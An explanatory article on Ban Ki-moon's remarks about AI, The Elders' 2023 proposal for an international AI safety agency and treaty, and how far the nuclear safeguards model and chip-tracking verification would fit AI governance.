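# Ban Ki-moon's calls for global AI governance and an international oversight body

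## What Ban Ki-moon has said about AI

Ban Ki-moon, a diplomat from South Korea, led the United Nations (UN) from 2007 to 2016 as its eighth Secretary-General. Since leaving office, he has called on states to govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. The most detailed proposal that bears his name dates from May 2023, when he was Deputy Chair of The Elders, a group of independent former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela in 2007. The group called for a treaty and an international AI safety agency. Ban has also spoken about AI individually at conferences in Seoul, Manila and Shanghai, but those remarks are shorter and much milder than his joint statements.

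AI is a fairly small part of his public work. As Secretary-General he helped deliver two 2015 agreements, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's aims for 2030. Climate is still his main subject. In late October 2026 the foundation he leads was about to host a dialogue on clean energy in Seoul, according to The Korea Herald's *Ex-UN chief Ban-led foundation to hold high-level climate dialogue this week* (2026). He also chairs the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference of political and business leaders in China. *Ban Ki-moon*, a short biography from the International Political Science Association, credits him with over 20 positions, including president of the Global Green Growth Institute and chair of the International Olympic Committee's Ethics Commission.

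Ban joined The Elders in 2017, became Deputy Chair in 2018 and stepped down in June 2025 to become an Elder Emeritus. When the group announced the change in *Ban Ki-moon becomes Elder Emeritus*, it praised his work on conflict resolution, climate and nuclear disarmament but did not mention AI. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, now chairs The Elders, succeeding Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In a message published by The Elders (2026), Santos said he was pleased that Ban had agreed to address the UN Security Council in December 2025.

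Global AI governance means the rules, institutions and shared practices by which states jointly manage the development and use of AI. The term covers anything from annual meetings to compare evidence to binding safety limits checked by inspectors. António Guterres, Ban's successor, proposed a fairly demanding version to the Security Council in November 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. A speaker who calls for "governance" without naming a body, rule or power has not yet asked for much.

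In his known remarks on AI, Ban has not called it an existential threat, meaning a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future. The Elders apply the term to AI that lacks proper global regulation. Diplomats use it loosely. In September 2026, Guterres listed runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), although it is hard to see how inequality could end the species. Ban has used the term for climate change and, at the Seoul Defense Dialogue in October 2023, for the danger that North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles pose to South Korea. The Ban Ki-moon Foundation's *2023 Annual Report* summarizes the 2023 speech in Korean.

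### Early remarks and the 2023 interview

Ban was speaking about AI by September 2018, four years before ChatGPT. That month he gave a speech on human evolution and the AI revolution at the first Munhwa Future Report, a forum at the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry in Seoul. The organisers wanted to clear up misunderstandings about the technology. Other participants included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had both already warned in public about losing control of advanced AI. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Former Secretary General Ban Ki-moon spoke about human evolution and AI revolution* gives the theme of Ban's speech but does not quote it. Ban therefore had the opportunity to hear the case for worrying about advanced AI in 2018, but it is unknown whether he accepted it then.

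Ban's next recorded remarks on AI were friendly but bland, and did not call for regulation. He made them in a January 2023 video message to the new User Centric Artificial Intelligence Forum, co-chaired by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. Ban told the participants that personalised AI had stopped being exclusive property and become part of daily life, and that he hoped the forum would spread word of a better world through AI.

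Some time after ChatGPT appeared, Ban wrote an undated message to Seoul National University as honorary director of its Institute for Future Strategy. In the message, titled *Presenting solutions to the complex challenges we face through convergent academic research*, he wrote that making AI good for humanity would require international cooperation, a remedy for technological gaps between countries, and attention to ethics. He did not suggest who should do any of this. Most of the message is about the future of South Korea and the need for academic fields to work together.

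In May 2023, at the end of The Elders' board meeting in Seoul, Ban and Robinson gave a joint interview to the publisher of The Korea Times. Of Ban's interviews, this one most easily gives a false impression of his part, because the newspaper ran the story under a line crediting both of them with a call for collective action on AI regulation. In *The Elders stress intergenerational collaboration in addressing global challenges*, Kwon quoted Ban only on climate: carbon neutrality by 2050, the later target dates of China and India, and the lack of political will. Kwon did attribute to both of them the worry that AI could make the climate crisis harder to handle by spreading misinformation and weakening democracy, but the quotation that follows is Robinson's. Robinson is also the one quoted defending the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects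 whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, as a model for AI. Ban was Deputy Chair of the group that made the proposal and sat beside its chief advocate, which is decent evidence that he agreed but doesn't show how he would have argued for it.

### The call for an independent body

About six weeks later, on 13 July 2023, Ban made a similar demand himself at a forum in Seoul on digital civilisation and sustainability, which the Taejae Future Consensus Institute, a Korean think-tank, helped to organise. According to the Ban Ki-moon Foundation's summary, he said that cyberbullying, data leaks and fake news were endangering children, companies and the long-term safety of society, and that the AI age therefore needed a new institutional framework. He called for standards for AI development and an independent international body to monitor it.

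This is the only known statement by Ban alone that proposes such a body, and it amounts to one sentence. The Korean wording does not make clear whether the body would write standards or only oversee standards written by others. At least in the summary, he named no treaty, no parent organisation and no power to inspect or punish. The dangers he listed are mostly the familiar harms of social media and careless data handling. A body to deal with fake news would need quite different staff and powers from one meant to control dangerous AI models, and Ban did not say which he had in mind.

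No transcript confirms the foundation's summary, and a second account of the forum does not mention an international body. That account is a press release from the DQ Institute, which sets standards for digital skills and used the forum to launch a reporting standard for companies. The release quoted Ban on the private sector. He wanted to widen ESG, the environmental, social and governance criteria by which investors judge firms, to include digital safety, skills, inclusion and rights, and he mentioned "the global race for AI dominance" in passing. The omission is only weak evidence against the summary, because the institute would naturally pick out his words on corporate accountability. The foundation also had little reason to invent the demand for an international body, which fitted what Ban's group had just published.

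Ban's colleagues and his own government had already suggested what he was asking for. Three weeks before the forum, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol had proposed an international organisation to set digital norms and said it was desirable for a UN-affiliated agency to lead the effort, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Declares Paris Initiative*.

Ban can be far more specific when he is campaigning for an institution himself. In an April 2023 op-ed, which the foundation reprinted, he argued for a special international tribunal to try Russia's leaders for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. He said the law left a gap because Russia had not ratified the founding statute of the International Criminal Court and could veto any Security Council attempt to refer the case there. He wanted the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, to recommend the tribunal. He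 also explained why he thought a mixed court based on Ukrainian law would be worse, since it might fail to overcome the immunity of leaders and could put undue pressure on the Ukrainian government. No op-ed by Ban making a similar case for an AI agency or an AI treaty has come to light in Korean or English.

A speech Ban gave at another Seoul event on the same day as the digital forum may help explain why he wanted the AI body to be independent. The speech was about the release of waste water from the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Critics had alleged that Japan paid for the IAEA's report on the water, and protesters had opposed the agency's head entering the country. Ban called this irresponsible and dangerous. He also advised against taking the dispute to the General Assembly, because a majority vote would then settle a scientific question. The summary of the speech does not mention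 AI, so the connection is a guess. But the speech suggests that he preferred to leave technical questions to a technical agency rather than put them to a vote, even though he was willing to have the Assembly vote on a tribunal.

### Speeches since 2023

Ban seems not to have pressed his July proposal for a monitoring body. In October 2023, Korea University invited him and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, to give special lectures. Ban lectured on climate change and Horvitz on AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ban Ki-moon and Eric Horvitz... Korea University Special Lecture*. Ban returned to AI in December, in a keynote at a security forum. He said AI and other new technologies would contribute greatly to the SDGs, but he worried about the threats they would bring. This time he called for an inclusive discussion among interested parties about strengthening global governance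 and narrowing the digital divide. The summary of the keynote does not mention the monitoring body.

On 11 November 2025, five months after stepping down as Deputy Chair of The Elders, Ban spoke in Manila at the Asian Forum on Enterprise for Society, an event of the Asian Institute of Management. According to InsiderPH's *Ban Ki-moon*, he called AI a "powerful force" that was transforming every aspect of business, and said the coming decade would test how well leaders could balance innovation with responsibility. He named bias, privacy, job loss and the need for stronger digital governance and ethics as the challenges. He said the companies that succeeded would be those that used AI responsibly and in line with human values. He also told the audience that "AI is not replacing us", which is slightly at odds with his listing job loss as a challenge. In this speech, he identified climate change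 as the existential threat.

The Freeman's *Firms told to harness AI to achieve SDGs* (2025) focused on opportunity, quoting Ban as expecting AI to bring "immense opportunity" for the goals. In Seoul in 2023, by contrast, The Elders had urged a strong international governance structure, and Robinson had spoken of company heads who were frightened by technology they did not fully understand. In Manila, Ban was speaking to company heads and future managers, and he gave them the task of using AI responsibly. The phrase "stronger digital governance" could mean rules inside a firm as easily as rules between states.

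The audience explains some of this, but probably not all of it. Ban was speaking to academics, officials and business leaders at the 2026 Shanghai Forum, organised by Fudan University and Korea's Chey Institute for Advanced Studies. His central question was how to build a better system of global governance, so a call for an AI agency would have fitted easily. The organisers published the full speech, edited from a recording that Ban did not review, so it is also less likely here that a reporter left out the important part.

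Ban (2026) mentioned AI twice. Early in the speech, he said that advances in AI and biotechnology held great promise and produced "profound uncertainty", and he described a race between technological progress and the capacity of governance to keep up. He returned to AI under the third of his four principles, trust in a digital age, and said that without proper governance it could deepen inequality, widen the digital divide and worsen fragmentation. He asked for governance frameworks that would promote transparency, ensure accountability and guarantee equitable access, but he did not name an agency or treaty. He spent much more of the speech on how China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, and on his plea for the United States to return to it.

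In Shanghai, Ban warned about who gains from AI and who falls behind. He did not raise loss of control over the technology or human extinction. Many governments of poorer countries share his reasonable concern, but it leads to different institutions than a fear of losing control would. Equitable access requires money, training and computing power, whereas an agency on the nuclear model would exist mainly to check and restrain the technology. The Elders asked for both in 2023. Ban himself has spoken far more about access and responsible use, and he made his one request for a monitoring body without explaining how states would create it or what it could require of them.

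## The proposed AI safety agency and the treaty to create it

The Elders' call for an AI agency came out of their board meeting in Seoul at the end of May 2023, which Ban hosted. AI was a late addition to the group's work. Its strategy, launched at the start of that year, focused on three existential threats (the climate crisis, nuclear weapons and pandemics) and on continuing conflict. In *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*, Ernesto Zedillo described uncontrolled AI as an additional existential threat that had become much more prominent since the members last met, in London in October 2022. ChatGPT appeared between the two meetings. The members considered what AI meant for their programmes and issued a statement on 31 May, as the meeting ended.

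Most of the meeting was not about AI. The public event was a discussion of how Asia could reach net zero emissions, and Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, also wrote at length about North Korea and nuclear disarmament. All eleven Elders signed the AI statement, with Ban's name second, after Robinson's. The only personal comment in the statement is from Robinson, who compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in 1945. It is not public who first suggested the agency or who drafted the text.

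### The argument for an agency

The Elders wrote that AI could do great good in areas such as health and education, but that without proper global regulation its extraordinary rate of progress posed an existential threat to humanity. They gave an accidental nuclear launch and an engineered pandemic as examples of catastrophe, and warned that terrorists and governments could misuse the technology. They also listed dangers to democracy, human rights and the equal treatment of citizens.

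Both catastrophes fall under threats already in the group's strategy, which treats AI mainly as a factor that makes existing dangers worse. The Elders did not describe how an AI system might escape human control. Their phrase "uncontrolled AI" could mean AI that no government regulates or AI that its operators cannot stop.

The Elders were blunter about self-regulation. Governments had taken a permissive approach to the internet, and The Elders thought the possible consequences of AI too catastrophic to repeat it. As evidence, they cited the many chief executives who were admitting that they were creating systems whose application nobody fully understood. They also cited a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that industry leaders had just signed and that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This is good evidence that the people building AI were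 worried, but weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe was, and The Elders offered no estimate. They appealed to precaution, the principle that governments should act against a grave danger before they have proof of it.

The Elders gave little argument against leaving AI to separate national governments, beyond calling for a response that was multilateral and not "uncoordinated". The usual argument is that a company barred from building a dangerous system in one country could build it in another, and that an engineered pandemic would spread far beyond the country with the weak rules. That is a strong case for coordination, but states can coordinate without a new agency, for instance by agreeing on common standards and enforcing them at home. For the agency itself, The Elders relied on the claim that no existing international body had the mandate and expertise "to do all this". An existing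 body might well have managed part of the work, so their claim depends on the different jobs belonging together.

### What the agency would do

The Elders called for a "new global architecture" to manage powerful AI within robust safety protocols, ensure that its use was consistent with international law and human rights treaties, and share its benefits with poorer countries. They mentioned the agency only in the next paragraph and did not say that it would do all of this work, though that is a natural inference. They cited the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as models. Under the NPT, most states renounce nuclear weapons in return for civil nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament.

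Almost everything else about the agency is undecided, including which systems it would cover. A bank's software for scoring loan applicants can treat citizens unequally even though it cannot help anyone design a virus. Covering every system that might threaten equal treatment would mean regulating a large share of the world's ordinary software, while covering only the most powerful models would miss much of the discrimination that worried The Elders.

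The Elders also did not say who would carry out inspections. The agency could employ its own inspectors or rely on reports from national regulators. In either case, governments would need domestic laws giving inspectors access, since private companies own most of the relevant models and computers. The Elders specified no penalty for states or companies that break the rules, such as lost voting rights, trade restrictions or referral to the Security Council. Nor did they say how members would vote. One vote per state would put the countries with the leading AI companies in a small minority, while many other states would see reserved seats for those countries as favoring the powerful. The Elders also did not say who would pay for the agency, which is an important question if it is meant to spread AI's benefits as well as check its dangers.

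A one-page appeal from retired leaders does not have to settle all this, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been more specific that same month about the powers an agency could have. It suggested that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power, according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), a Reuters report.

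### From a request to a treaty

The Elders encouraged a country or group of countries to ask the International Law Commission (ILC), through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty establishing the agency. The ILC is a permanent body of legal experts who serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Statute of the International Law Commission* tasks it with preparing draft conventions on subjects that international law does not yet regulate, a description that largely fits AI.

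1. A state makes the proposal. It may send one directly to the ILC, but the International Law Commission's *About the Commission* notes that states rarely do. Proposals normally come from the Assembly after its legal committee, the Sixth Committee, has considered them.
2. The Assembly asks the ILC to take up the subject, usually on the Sixth Committee's recommendation.
3. The ILC questions governments about their law and practice, writes a draft with explanations, invites comments and revises the text.
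4. The Assembly decides what to do with the result. It can negotiate a treaty itself, call a diplomatic conference or put the draft aside.
5. Governments sign the agreed treaty and then ratify it, and it takes effect once enough of them have done so.

Consulting governments takes time. The International Law Commission (ILC) finished first versions of two texts in its 2026 session and gave governments until 1 December 2027 to comment, according to its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026). The fourth step has no deadline. The ILC lists its 2001 articles on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts among the texts on which the Assembly has yet to make a final decision. It also says its recent work has leaned towards guidelines and conclusions that are not meant to become treaties.

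Choosing the International Law Commission (ILC) would not fill the gaps in the proposal either. Its members could quickly draft a voting clause, but whether the United States and China should have permanent seats on the agency's board is a political question. The ILC has recognised that the acceptability of a draft is essentially a matter of policy for states. Any government making the request would have to answer some of these political questions for the ILC or leave them to the diplomats in step four.

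### How long the International Criminal Court took

The best precedent is the International Criminal Court, because there too the ILC drafted the founding text of a new institution. UN committees had already written draft statutes for a court in the early 1950s, but in 1954 the General Assembly postponed the matter until states could agree on a definition of aggression. They agreed on one in 1974, but the Assembly still did not act on the court.

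Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea in a letter of 21 August 1989. In her *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1989), Marjorie Thorpe, its UN representative, asked for a court to try drug traffickers who could evade national courts, and warned that the trade threatened "to engulf small States". This is encouraging for The Elders' plan in one respect, because a small country with no special power over the subject was able to start the process.

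In December 1989 the Assembly asked the ILC to look at the question again. It did not tell the ILC to draft a statute "as a matter of priority" until 25 November 1992, according to *A record number of consensus resolutions*. The ILC delivered in 1994 and recommended a conference to negotiate the treaty. The Assembly instead set up a committee that met twice in 1995, and then another that held six sessions between 1996 and 1998. The conference opened in Rome in June 1998. On 17 July, 120 states voted for the treaty, 7 against and 21 abstained, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC history*, which lists the United States and China among the seven.

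The treaty needed 60 ratifications to take effect. On 11 April 2002 ten countries submitted theirs together, bringing the total to 66. The United Nations announced that the treaty would take effect on 1 July, nearly thirteen years after Thorpe's letter.

An AI treaty that kept the same pace from the day of The Elders' statement would take effect in April 2036. Faster drafting would not help much, because the ILC needed less than two years once the Assembly had made the statute a priority, while negotiation and ratification took about four years each. Even so, Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the preparatory commission, said the treaty had taken effect much sooner than anyone expected after the Rome conference, according to UN News' *Ratification ceremony at UN paves way for International Criminal Court*. The end of the Cold War had made cooperation easier, and mass killings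 in Bosnia and Rwanda had shown why a court was needed.

AI develops on a shorter timescale. The Elders' strategy did not list AI among its existential threats, but about five months later they issued a statement calling it one. They considered the speed of AI's progress dangerous, yet they proposed a treaty, which is one of the slower ways of making law. Delay would also do more damage to an AI treaty than it did to the court. Murder and torture were much the same crimes in 2002 as in 1994, but a treaty that defined dangerous AI by the systems of 2023 would be out of date long before it took effect. The negotiators could let the agency update its technical rules without a new treaty, but governments would then have to ratify the original without knowing what those rules would later require.

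States can move faster when they want to. While the court was still being planned, the Security Council set up two temporary tribunals, one for the former Yugoslavia and one for Rwanda. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a step, and they include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

### States that stay outside

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. States that voted for the Rome Statute had no duty to join the International Criminal Court. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *When does the ICC Statute enter into force?* explains that the 139 states that signed still had to ratify it to become members, and that it takes effect for later members only after they join. By October 2024, the court had 125 member states, while 29 states had signed without ratifying and 2 had withdrawn, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Trinidad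 & Tobago and the Rome Statute*.

The International Criminal Court can work without every country as a member, since it can try foreigners for crimes committed on a member's territory. Missing members would limit an AI agency more. If the United States and China stayed out, as they have stayed out of the court, the agency would have no right to enter the laboratories where companies build most of the advanced systems, even if 120 other countries had ratified the treaty. Members could still ban the sale of unchecked systems in their own markets, which might persuade some companies to cooperate, but a ban would not affect systems that a government or company kept for its own use.

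### Support without a request

A global AI agency was a popular idea in 2023. On 12 June, less than two weeks after The Elders' statement, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Inquirer Business presents this as support for a proposal by AI executives and does not mention The Elders. Guterres also pointed out that "only member states can create it", so his backing could not start the treaty process.

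President Yoon could have started the effort to create the agency. On 20 September he told the General Assembly that the misuse of AI to spread fake news put freedom and the market economy at risk, and he called for a UN body to regulate the digital sphere. According to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for UN to regulate AI* (2023), he promised a global forum in South Korea to discuss such an agency. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted a future regulator based in London.

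Yoon had received nine of The Elders, Ban among them, on 30 May, but the evidence suggests little connection between that meeting and his speech. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *President Yoon pledges 'responsible, contributory diplomacy' to Elders* lists North Korea, Ukraine and green technology among the subjects they discussed and does not mention AI. Yoon's concern with fake news and digital rules, which he had already raised in Paris in June, is also quite different from a concern with nuclear accidents and engineered pandemics.

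No state appears to have made the request that The Elders asked for. Some delegations came closest in the Sixth Committee's debate of October 2024, when they suggested that the ILC look at new technologies in international relations, such as AI. The UN Secretariat's *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2025) covers this suggestion in half a sentence, alongside investment law and cyberspace, and mentions no treaty or agency. By then Robinson had repeated the call, in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

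The ILC has not taken up AI by itself. In 2025 the UN's financial crisis cut its session to five weeks. The new subjects it chose that year included compensation for wrongful acts and due diligence, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-sixth Session (2025)*. Due diligence, the care that states must take to prevent harm to others, could one day affect how governments supervise AI companies. The Assembly's resolution on that session took note of the new subjects and recommended that the ILC continue with its current ones, according to a summary by the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. In 2026 the ILC added topics on obligations owed to all states and on investment law, but again none on AI.

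## How far the nuclear model fits AI

The nuclear system that The Elders wanted to copy consists of a treaty, the NPT, and an inspectorate, the IAEA. Associated Press' *Former UN chief says risks of nuclear conflict 'are higher'* calls the NPT a "grand global bargain", in which the nuclear powers promised to disarm and other states got access to civil nuclear energy in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the treaty. According to the agency, Article 3 of the NPT requires every state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with it.

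IAEA inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them, but nobody has similar powers to check whether the nuclear powers are disarming.

### How safeguards work

A state first declares the type, quantity, location and use of its nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. Inspectors compare each facility's records with the state's reports, measure the material and take environmental samples. Between visits, tamper-proof seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved the material. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can carry out a special inspection. This work follows an annual cycle that ends with a conclusion about each state, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*.

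Accurate records of declared nuclear material can't reveal a plant that a state never declared. After inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some states, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. In states that accept it, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. The protocol is voluntary, so the most worrying states can refuse the most intrusive inspections, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

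When inspectors find a problem, the IAEA's Board of Governors judges whether the state has broken its agreement and can report the breach (US Department of Energy, 2021). The report can go to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Council's five veto-holders are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises.

IAEA safeguards depend on measuring a scarce material. The agency's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from a bomb's critical mass. The glossary also estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would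 need 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA uses both sets of figures to decide how much missing material its inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon.

### The case for copying it

Robinson made the political argument in her joint interview with Ban in Seoul. She called the IAEA "kind of a good model" because countries had agreed not to seek "nuclear energy" (as Kwon quoted her; she evidently meant nuclear weapons) in return for civil energy. She argued that countries affected by AI but not responsible for it should likewise benefit, through fairer digital access.

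This would give poorer countries a reason to join, but Robinson did not say what they would promise in return. A country with no prospect of building a leading AI model gives up little by renouncing one. Most of the restraint would have to come from the countries and companies that are ahead, which is almost the reverse of the NPT.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that countries be allowed to import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of advanced AI. Importing countries would accept rules and monitoring in return for hardware they could not easily make themselves. Belfield cites The Elders among the early supporters of an "IAEA for AI".

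Belfield also argues that AI hardware is in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. The agency also would not need all its powers at the start. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it expanded them over decades.

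### What inspectors would count

Four weeks after The Elders' statement, the security researchers Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis rejected the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for the London think-tank Chatham House. They were answering similar proposals from Guterres and from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They argued that building a nuclear weapon requires special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can measure. But AI is essentially software with uses throughout society, and they thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as developers release more models openly.

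They also said that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and that speculation about one distracted from harm to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Belfield replied that the leading governments already agreed that advanced AI could threaten national security. He accepted that scientists disagreed about future systems, and hoped that government testing would supply the evidence. That seems a fair answer, since an agency could be worth having even if AI could never cause human extinction. But uncertainty about the risk does affect how much intrusion governments will tolerate, and after Hiroshima there was no such uncertainty about the danger of nuclear weapons.

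Belfield replies that the point about software applies to a finished model but not to making one. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, and a great deal of electricity.

An international oversight body could count most of the world's advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million such chips, of which researchers using public information had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. How easily anyone could find such sites depends on their size, which the paper measures in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

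| H100 equivalents | Power needed | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice.

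AI also has no agreed equivalent of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a certain amount of computation. The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. By a rough calculation, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach the lowest limit in about a month, in a building that looks like a small hospital from the air. Unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the right limit also falls from year to year, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation.

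The best response is to track chips from the factory, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's supply chain. Inspectors would then only have to search for chips that their owners had hidden before the agreement began.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. An inspector can infer something about uranium's purpose from its level of enrichment, because weapons need a much higher level than power stations do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that an inspector in a data centre would find no such physical trace to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation.

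Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for substitutes. They propose security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They would add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They find a plausible answer to every technical problem they identify, but many of the devices do not exist yet, and they expect states could get around the early versions. Methods that rely on people are closer to ready, although a small, loyal team might keep a secret.

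Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because they think physical access to data centres can often make up for immature technology. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes this idea furthest. Inspectors and monitoring equipment would watch declared sites continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Requiring this shutdown would be effective, because it is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to work out what it is computing, but it would be extremely expensive for the owners.

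Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware tools and found that those most useful for checking a treaty were the least developed. Ansari estimates that the most important ones need six to eight years or more, while chip production may stay concentrated enough to impose them only until sometime between 2032 and 2036. That leaves little room for delay, since an AI treaty that took as long as the International Criminal Court's would arrive right at the end of this period.

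Afina and Lewis's objection is strongest after a model has been trained. Anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can copy them, and no agency could recall a model once its developer had published it. Ansari notes that the largest models run to terabytes, which might make theft a little easier to notice. Inspectors can measure isotopes, but they have no instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is. The nuclear model therefore fits the building of the most powerful systems reasonably well, at least while they need so many chips, but fits their later spread badly.

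### Whether companies and rivals would let inspectors in

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an American think-tank, argues against using the IAEA as a model because private companies dominate AI. He says an organisation designed to monitor governments and nuclear plants is a poor fit for a field of technology firms, start-ups and universities. He would rather have existing UN agencies handle AI within their own areas of work.

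Private ownership of AI is a weaker objection to the nuclear model than it seems. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors, in Japan for example, because the government has agreed to inspections and requires the owners to allow them. An AI treaty could work the same way, and Belfield thinks it could concentrate on five to ten companies.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the finished product, which both the company and its government would have good reason to fear. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to check whether a company followed the rules without revealing the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that rivals would not have to agree on a processor they both trust. It does not try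 to determine whether a company's declared work is allowed.

The NPT offers little evidence that rival powers would accept inspections of their most sensitive sites. The IAEA applies safeguards in the five recognised nuclear powers only under voluntary offers and at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The United States and China are in a similar position in AI to those five powers.

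The better precedent is the series of nuclear arms treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's forces. The last of these, New START, has expired. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes US Vice President JD Vance saying that he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Inspections are meant to remove that doubt, but each side would first have to let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the United States and China would check each other.

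Rivals could begin with something less intrusive than on-site inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer trusted servers in known places, though the method gives no other information about the chip.

### Kirchschläger's broader agency

Peter Kirchschläger, a Swiss ethicist, wants the UN to create an International Data-Based Systems Agency ("data-based systems" is his preferred term for AI). In his April 2024 column *AI needs UN oversight*, he called the IAEA the best model because it is one of the few UN agencies with "teeth". He cited The Elders' request for an agency and the treaty route they suggested in support.

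Kirchschläger's agency would go further than theirs by helping to decide which AI products could go on the market. It would also protect human rights from a system's design to its use. The IAEA does not license reactors for sale, so Kirchschläger would need a different model for market approval. The obvious one is a medicines regulator, and Afina and Lewis recommended something similar to the US Food and Drug Administration as an alternative to the nuclear approach. They disagree with Kirchschläger about the IAEA but agree that someone should examine AI products before release.

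Kirchschläger also gives the IAEA too much credit. He writes that an international regime with strong enforcement curtailed nuclear research and development after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But three countries had tested nuclear weapons before the IAEA existed, and the American and Soviet arsenals grew enormously after its creation. The agency's main achievement, a valuable one, has been helping to stop weapons from spreading to many more countries. An AI agency with the same record would leave the leading developers free to continue.

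### Ban's warning about unequal promises

Ban knows the nuclear system well. In a late-2016 speech (*Secretary-General's remarks on "Future of Multilateral Disarmament" at New York University*), he recalled chairing the body in Vienna preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The 1996 treaty is still not in force, but its network for detecting nuclear explosions already operates provisionally. This is an encouraging precedent for AI because it suggests that governments can build the means to check compliance with a treaty before they have all ratified it.

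As Secretary-General, Ban proposed a five-point disarmament plan in 2008. He later summarised it as requiring that disarmament enhance security, be reliably verified, be rooted in legal obligations, be visible to the public and anticipate emerging dangers from conventional weapons. The AI agency he endorsed in 2023 fits the demands for verification and legal obligations quite closely. In the 2016 speech he listed autonomous weapons among the technologies that disarmament should cover and said the best time to act was "before an arms race begins", but he did not propose inspections of civilian AI. He also complained that a single country could block the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had failed for two decades to agree on a programme of work.

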